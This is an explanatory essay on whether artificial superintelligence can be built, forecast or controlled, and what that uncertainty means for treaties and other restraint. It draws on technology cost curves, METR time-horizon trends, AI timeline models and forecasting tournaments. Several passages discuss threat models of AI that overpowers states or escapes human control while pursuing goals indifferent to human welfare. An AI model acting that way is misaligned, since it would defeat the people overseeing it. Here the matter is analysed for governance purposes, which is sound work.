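# Predicting and controlling the course of computing: what uncertainty about superintelligence means for governance

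## The questions and how they depend on one another

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several leading AI companies say they aim to. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether ASI can be built, how soon, and whether people could control it. They also disagree about whether governments should slow its development or forbid it. Public argument tends to focus on these policy questions, but much of the disagreement about them comes from disagreement about the technology.

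Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no technical method in sight would let people stay in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves, and that governments should therefore prohibit anyone from building it. The article appeared in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had earlier taken nearly the opposite view while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. 21st Century Chronicle reports that he compared worrying about how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He added that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a huge mistake. In an interview with Time, *Yann LeCun*, he said that no one in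 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers on board without testing it.

LeCun was not answering Miotti, but they disagree about more than the treaty. Miotti thinks that within a few years ASI could take so few resources to build that no one could monitor the work. LeCun thinks the field has yet to invent such a machine, and he expects ordinary engineering to make it controllable step by step, whereas Miotti sees no way to control it. The jet comparison assumes that developers can recover from failures, as aircraft engineers could when they crashed a prototype, studied the wreck and built another. But Miotti describes systems able to overpower a state's security forces, and developers might not get another chance after the first serious failure of such a system. If LeCun came to think that a failed test could do irreversible harm, or Miotti came to think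 that developers could safely test increasingly capable systems, either man would have reason to change his mind about a ban without changing his values.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well beyond it. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), uses AGI more loosely, for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. An October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence for now, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defined it by ability alone, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Miotti's definition adds that superintelligent AI would be "fully autonomous, and able to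 overpower countries' national security institutions", which makes a controllable superintelligence very nearly a contradiction in terms. The hardest question in the dispute is whether superintelligence can be controlled, and a definition by ability leaves it open where Miotti's all but settles it in advance.

The question of whether people can build ASI covers three separate claims: that ASI is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in physics or logic rules it out; that developers could reach it by extending techniques they already have; and that they could reach it by a given date. In his turbojet comparison, LeCun more or less takes the first claim for granted. His doubts are about the method. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a summary of a public conversation, he called large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn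 from huge quantities of text) a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI or superintelligence. He argued that they lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Someone who holds that view can still expect other methods to produce ASI eventually.

Controllability is whether people could direct, correct and stop an ASI once it exists. They might have some of these abilities without the others. An operator might, for example, be able to switch a machine off but have no reliable way to make it pursue the right goal. The problem can arise even if the machine is not hostile. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, found that careful writers on the subject reject the robot uprising of the films and worry instead about a capable system pursuing a goal to which human welfare is irrelevant. Eden put "Can AI be controlled?"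 first on a list of open questions.

Unlike controllability, which concerns machines, control of the trajectory concerns whether societies can choose which computing technologies people develop, how fast and in what order. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development, which people calling for regulation tend to conflate. Governments can regulate how people use AI inside their own borders, and many already do. Koonin thinks it is harder to regulate the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier, because the structure of the field makes the usual regulatory tools less effective.

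Restraint means deliberately slowing, setting conditions on, or forbidding the development of a technology. Miotti wants to forbid the development of superintelligence. Setting conditions may have wider appeal. In polling that accompanied the October 2025 statement, 64% of American adults agreed that developers should not build superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025). This position makes restraint depend on controllability, and leaves open what should happen if no one ever proves that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

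### Where the ideas came from

The idea that technical progress might accelerate until it breaks with the past is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

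The modern version usually starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who is supposed to have said in conversation that ever faster technical progress seemed to approach an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The remark survives through his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, who reported it in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir for the American Mathematical Society published the year after von Neumann died. Ulam had known him for 25 years, but when he sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he apologised that he had written it "in haste" and had not yet corrected it. The remark is one man's recollection of a conversation and should not be given much weight as a forecast, though none of this makes it doubtful that von Neumann said it.

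In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes the first ultraintelligent machine exists and doesn't show how anyone would build it. It also needs a premise that the short version leaves out, which is that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Without that premise, progress could slow down even after machines took over AI research. It therefore helps to distinguish recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a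 growing share of the research that produces better AI, from an intelligence explosion, in which the process feeds on itself and progress accelerates sharply.

In 1983, by Fisher and Severini's account, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published the first statement that the singularity was inevitable. He was surer of the outcome than of the route to it, writing that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important". In a paper for NASA ten years later, he named three mechanisms. Two were already familiar, the constant acceleration of technology and the intelligence explosion. The third, competition, was new. Whoever first built superintelligent machines would gain so much that people would stop at nothing to be first. Because the prediction now depended partly on how people behave, evidence about rivals, including whether they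 ever agree to hold back, bears on it as much as evidence about computers does.

Later writers used "singularity" to cover several ideas. Eden found three common elements in careful accounts of it: acceleration, superintelligence, and a discontinuity beyond which no one can predict what will happen. A writer can accept some of these without the others. Eden notes that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the step to superintelligence would matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

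### Why one answer leaves the others open

Good's paper illustrates how little we can infer about one sense of feasibility from another. Besides making the argument for an intelligence explosion, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did. That miss counts against Good's sense of timing but hardly at all against the argument, which includes no date. Even a sound argument in principle would not have made the forecast correct. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar distinction, saying that a radical transformation requires both that present trends continue and that superintelligence be technically feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions likely but not certain.

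Showing that superintelligence can be built would not show whether people could control it. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect that the machine would be docile, or to rule it out.

The two questions are still connected, because the method of building ASI affects the prospects for controlling it. Good believed that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. That understanding might also give them some idea why their machine did what it did. Miotti, by contrast, describes present systems as grown from enormous amounts of data and opaque even to the engineers who grow them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario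 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside these models. If similar methods produce ASI, experience with controlling today's models is directly relevant. If LeCun is right that ASI needs a different design, that experience is less relevant, whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

Even if someone found a reliable method of control, another company or country could ignore it and press on. Miotti therefore argues that a scientific breakthrough would not remove the need for government action. It is also possible that nobody could control ASI once it was built, but that societies could manage never to build it. Miotti thinks they could, for now, because the industry has a few chokepoints where governments can intervene. One firm in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips; one Dutch firm, ASML,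 builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs; and the leading designs come overwhelmingly from the American company Nvidia. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible on satellite images. But Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to erode this advantage. So the date by which ASI becomes feasible affects both how urgently a treaty is needed and whether it can be enforced, since a treaty that would work in one decade might be useless in the next.

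Beliefs about these questions also affect the answers. Fisher and Severini argue that confidence in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, and that people who race because they think the outcome is inevitable help bring it about. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) goes further and treats inevitability as a story that technology's "prophets" promote, along with the claim that only they can keep humanity safe from what they build. This may well describe their interests, but it isn't evidence about whether ASI is feasible, since people can have selfish reasons for saying something true.

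AI policy would still matter even if we could firmly rule out ASI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. But they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both changed society a great deal. Fisher and Severini argue that whether AGI will transform society at all comes logically before whether the transformation will help or harm, and that people regularly skip to the second question in public debate.

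### What restraint would gain or cost

Together, the answers on feasibility and controllability leave three cases. The table assumes that restraint works, meaning that everyone able to build ASI refrains from doing so.

| Case | What restraint would gain | What restraint would cost |
|---|---|---|
| ASI is infeasible | Nothing against ASI, since the danger never arrives; perhaps fewer harms from lesser systems that the rules also cover | The effort of enforcement, and the benefits of any useful lesser AI that the rules also stop |
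| ASI is feasible and controllable | Time to test, and time to settle who will direct it | Delay or loss of ASI's benefits, on top of the costs in the first case |
| ASI is feasible and uncontrollable | Escape from a loss of control that might be permanent, or postponement if the restraint is temporary | The same costs as in the first case; little from ASI itself, since no one could have directed it to useful ends |

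The harm that rules on ASI would do depends largely on how broad they are. If ASI is infeasible, a prohibition on ASI alone would do very little harm, because it would forbid something nobody could do. Real rules have to act earlier, on chips, data centres or training methods that also have ordinary uses, and most of the harms in the table come from restricting these.

In the middle case, ASI is controllable, but that only means some people could direct it, without specifying which people. A perfectly obedient ASI in the hands of one government or company could be a disaster for everybody else. The size of the benefits is also uncertain. On a podcast from Persuasion, Fukuyama doubted that superintelligence would bring the explosive growth that some people predict, because growth requires many inputs besides intelligence. If he is right, waiting would mean giving up less than enthusiasts suppose,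 but that is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

If only some countries hold back, they bear the disadvantages of restraint, and if ASI is feasible and uncontrollable, they may gain only a delay before someone else builds it. Miotti answers that countries in the agreement would deter the others with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Koonin's doubts about governing the frontier apply most strongly here. Weighing the three cases when nobody knows which one holds is a problem for formal decision models.

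No single kind of evidence can answer all of these questions. Arguments of principle can show that ASI is possible or impossible if their premises hold, but not when it would arrive. Long-run records of technologies show whether progress has been regular enough to extrapolate, and forecasts whose dates have passed show how well earlier extrapolations did. Surveys measure what experts believe and how far they disagree, but they do not measure when something will happen. Theorems about control hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a real ASI would meet them. Experiments and incidents show how present systems behave and fail, but a much more capable system may behave differently. On restraint, formal models show what follows from stated risks and payoffs, and laboratory games test what volunteers do when they do not know how far they can go before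 triggering a loss. Historical cases can show whether states have agreed to limit a technology and kept their word. Miotti relies on the nuclear precedent but also insists that nuclear weapons stay under human control and ASI would not, so even on his account the precedent covers only the part of the problem that concerns relations between governments.

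## Can technological change be predicted? Arguments of principle and long-run records

Any claim that ASI will arrive by a given date is a forecast about technology. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought he could prove that some forecasts of this kind are impossible. He gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out where it is going. In outline:

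1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least for the last few centuries. Popper's reason for the second is that if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will find out only tomorrow. Someone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. He also argued more formally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can obtain its own future results ahead of time, because by the time it has worked them out they are no longer in the future. He thought the same held for a society of predictors who share their findings. If he was right, even an ASI could not foresee its own discoveries.

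The argument rules out predicting the content of discoveries, but not their rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, without being able to describe the manufacturing methods engineers would use thirty years later. A life insurer can likewise estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Popper himself allowed for limited forecasts, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

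How much Popper's argument matters for ASI depends on how developers would build it. If they can build it by extending current methods, forecasting the date mostly means forecasting rates of progress, and the argument is no obstacle. If LeCun is right that the field still lacks the right method, a forecaster also has to estimate how many ideas are missing, which is hard because nobody has had them yet. Even a long record of steady progress would not show how many are still needed.

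### Predicting an agent smarter than the forecaster

Some writers on the singularity argue that forecasting will stop working once machines are smarter than people, because only a forecaster at least as smart as such a machine could predict what it would do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers with an example from chess. Nobody weaker than the chess program Stockfish 17 can predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. Yet almost anyone can predict that it will beat them. In the same way, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

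The example refutes the claim that nothing about a smarter agent is predictable. But the forecaster knows Stockfish's goal, because its programmers built it to win at chess. If nobody knew an ASI's aims, the same forecaster could be confident that it would achieve them and still have no idea what the world would look like afterwards. Chess is also a closed game in which both players see the whole board, and luck and missing information matter more outside it.

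In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) looked for limits on prediction that would hold however intelligent the forecaster was. Their main example is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until the original measurements are useless. Weather simulations are informative for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place. Better instruments could extend that period somewhat, but not indefinitely, because uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually grows to the scale of storms. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for similar reasons, which might make people harder for an ASI to manipulate.

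Commenters on their post replied that an agent can control a system without predicting it in detail. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. One commenter added that this takes continual intervention, so an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses its influence over it. Forecasters can also sometimes predict a chaotic system's averages when they can't predict its details. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Records of past technologies give some idea of whether technical progress has averages that dependable.

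### Curves fitted after the fact

Henry Adams thought he had found a "Law of Acceleration" in world coal output, which by his figures had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, output would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew roughly tenfold.

His date of 2025 came from a second, stranger calculation, in a 1909 essay where Adams supposed that each phase in the history of thought lasts for the square root of the length of the phase before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, the limit would come in 2025. Nothing in the historical record fixed where a phase began or ended, and moving one boundary by a century moved the limit by about a century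 too. The rule also depends on the unit of time. If the 300-year phase is counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years.

Fisher and Severini describe a more careful successor, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. He argues that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so technology as a whole keeps accelerating. This answers the objection that no single trend lasts for ever. But someone still has to choose which technologies and milestones to include, and anyone who chooses them afterwards can make many different curves fit. A fairer test is to fix a rule first, hide the later data, and see how well the rule forecasts them.

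### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran this kind of test on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, using yearly records that covered 10 to 39 years. Two of the six laws they compared matter most here. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by about the same percentage each time cumulative production (everything the industry has ever made) doubles.

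For each technology, the researchers fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it. Information technology improved much faster than most of the other technologies, but along the same kind of curve.

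The two laws performed so similarly because they are equivalent when production grows exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues found that it had done so, at least roughly, in almost every case. Moore's law makes cost proportional to e^(−at), where t is time and a is the yearly rate of improvement. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x is proportional to e^(gt), then replacing t in the first formula gives the second, with w = a/g. For example, if a is 0.10 and g is 0.30, cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years and cost falls by 21% with each doubling. Both laws describe that record perfectly. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

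Moore's law and Wright's law make similar forecasts, but they have very different implications for slowing a technology down. If Moore's law is literally true, progress depends on time and cutting production would make no difference, whereas under Wright's law an industry that stops producing stops improving. To tell which is right, researchers would need technologies whose production fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had hardly any. The long-run records therefore mostly cover industries that kept expanding, and they are weak evidence that progress would continue if an industry were restrained. Chip manufacturers also planned around Moore's law with a shared roadmap, which helped keep it true.

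### How quickly forecasts go wrong

A planner needs to know how far off a forecast is likely to be as well as which law to use. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate. After a bad year, cost starts again from its new and higher level, and nothing pulls it back to the old trend line. From this they derived how large the error of a simple extrapolation should be:

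Expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead, and m, which must be greater than three, is the number of yearly changes used to make the forecast. The error is measured in the logarithm of cost, in units of the technology's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly shocks). The first term, t, comes from future shocks over the forecast period. The second, t²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the volatility too, and is close to one when the record is long. The two terms are equal when t equals m, so when a forecast covers more years than the record, the error in the drift matters more than future shocks.

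For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.50, a fall in cost of about 39% a year, and a volatility of 0.24. If a forecaster with data on ten yearly changes looks ten years ahead, the terms in the second bracket add up to 20, and multiplying by 9/7 gives 25.7. Multiplying the square root of that, 5.07, by the volatility gives a typical error of 1.22 in the logarithm of the cost, or a factor of about 3.4 in the cost itself. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall, so with a typical error the actual fall would be about 44-fold or 500-fold.

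Farmer and Lafond then checked the formula against more than 6,000 forecasts that someone could have made in the past. Errors grew with time at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. They attribute this to shocks that tend to come in runs, with one good year making another more likely. The table extends the transistor example, still with ten yearly changes, and doubles the squared error in the last two columns.

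| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | Typical error by the formula | Typical error with squared errors doubled | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.4 | factor of 5.6 | 3½ |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 8 | factor of 20 | 6 |

Because transistors improved so fast, an error by a factor of 20 in forecasting their cost means they reach a given cost about six years earlier or later than predicted. Technologies that improved faster also tended to be more volatile, nearly in proportion. The cost of a fast-moving technology may therefore be hard to forecast, even if the date it reaches a given cost is not much harder to forecast than for a slower technology.

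These results are fairly good for such a simple method, and they compare well with some expert judgement. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. But they started with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved. They left out nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, and a forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry would not have known to do that. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than the extrapolations implied on forecasts of more than 11 years. And all the records track the cost of things that already existed. A cost curve for computing can show when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but not whether that amount is enough for ASI.

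### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasters predict only that some invention will exist by a certain time. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had come about in time. About 80% of those in computing and communications had, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends of falling cost and rising performance in computing, which Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate.

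In 2013, Fye and colleagues compared a larger collection of technology forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots did better than the rest, though they could not tell why from their data. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which counts against the common belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

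*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies to be poor. Consistent with Albright's explanation, it suggests that the magazine probably paid too much attention to advances in science and might have done better by watching for components that were already improving rapidly, such as integrated circuits.

For a long time, forecasts of AI itself had no such trend to build on. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. If people in different decades all answer "about twenty years", their answers are little help in estimating the date. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, but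 Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found an error behind that comparison, so it deserves less weight. Most of these predictions gave only a date, whereas a forecaster who extrapolates a measured quantity can discover within a year or two that the trend has changed.

### An AI trend: time horizons

The best-known such quantity for AI is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time and finds the length at which success is 50%. A time horizon of one hour therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

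In March 2025 METR estimated that the leading model's horizon was about one hour and was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, twenty months later. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

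Much of the gap comes from the choice of period. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from one hour in March 2025, those rates lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Period used | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
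| 210 days | The long-run trend | 7½ hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August | 23 hours |

The 2025 rate gave a close forecast. But there was a good case beforehand for using the long-run rate, because a few months of data on a few models give a poor estimate of a trend. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts across the technologies they studied, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. For time horizons, the longest record gave the worst forecast because progress had sped up.

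Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to judge such a change from one result. In January 2026 her median prediction was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In response, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. However, the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median.

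The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR had introduced a revised set in January, but even that had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update. The estimates of one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 therefore come from different sets of tasks, and some of the apparent growth could be due to that difference.

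Measurement error probably doesn't explain most of the measured growth in time horizons. After the January revision, METR (2026) still found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, close to the earlier figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect the early and late figures alike and largely cancel out of the growth rate. The growth rate would be biased, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

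The same proportional increase in the time horizon is not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the evidence from the older part of the trend, when models were moving through this easier range. It does not account for the growth since March 2025, which began at about an hour, where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily again.

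A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR's own results are also uneven across tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The time horizon has grown fastest on tasks that a computer can check automatically, which developers can train models on intensively. ASI would also have to be far better than people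 at tasks that can't be checked this way.

### Turning the trend into dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has built a model that converts such measurements into dates. The group built it after publishing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, in 2025. The model first estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecaster supplies the current time horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. In the model, progress then speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

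In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New results from METR led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at an 80% success rate from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

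Both changes matter even without acceleration. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 months at Kokotajlo's new one, which brings the date forward by 15 months. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. METR's measurements support the first change fairly directly. The second is a judgement about how good an AI has to be to replace a company's engineers, and time horizon data can't settle it.

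The group came to see this as a serious weakness. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they did not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecast timelines became only slightly shorter.

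A much bigger change followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive settings of their August model had produced less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

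All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

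When an event with a modeled probability under 4% happens, it may be due to chance, but an error in the model is more likely. The group accepts that its model was wrong but has only tentative ideas about why. One of its new estimates still uses that model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, and gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these methods counts for less because several of them start from the same recent evidence about Anthropic.

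Outsiders also cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and there would be much less for the August model to explain. The group's grading of its own scenario had also shown slower progress for most of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. Their November calculation put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the grades average many measures across the industry, while the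 November figure estimates one quantity at one company.

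## Forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked

The AI Futures Project graded a scenario it had written. The test is harder when someone else writes the questions beforehand, collects probabilities from many people and scores them when the answers come in. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, set up such a test in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were either experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons or superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

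### What the tournament found

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
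| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so one mistaken belief about that would throw off every forecast in the table. Forecasters had already made this mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group has been reliably better at forecasting AI.

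The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, which suggests they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but machines removed 0.01 million.

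Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend method. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a skilled forecaster can add little on those.

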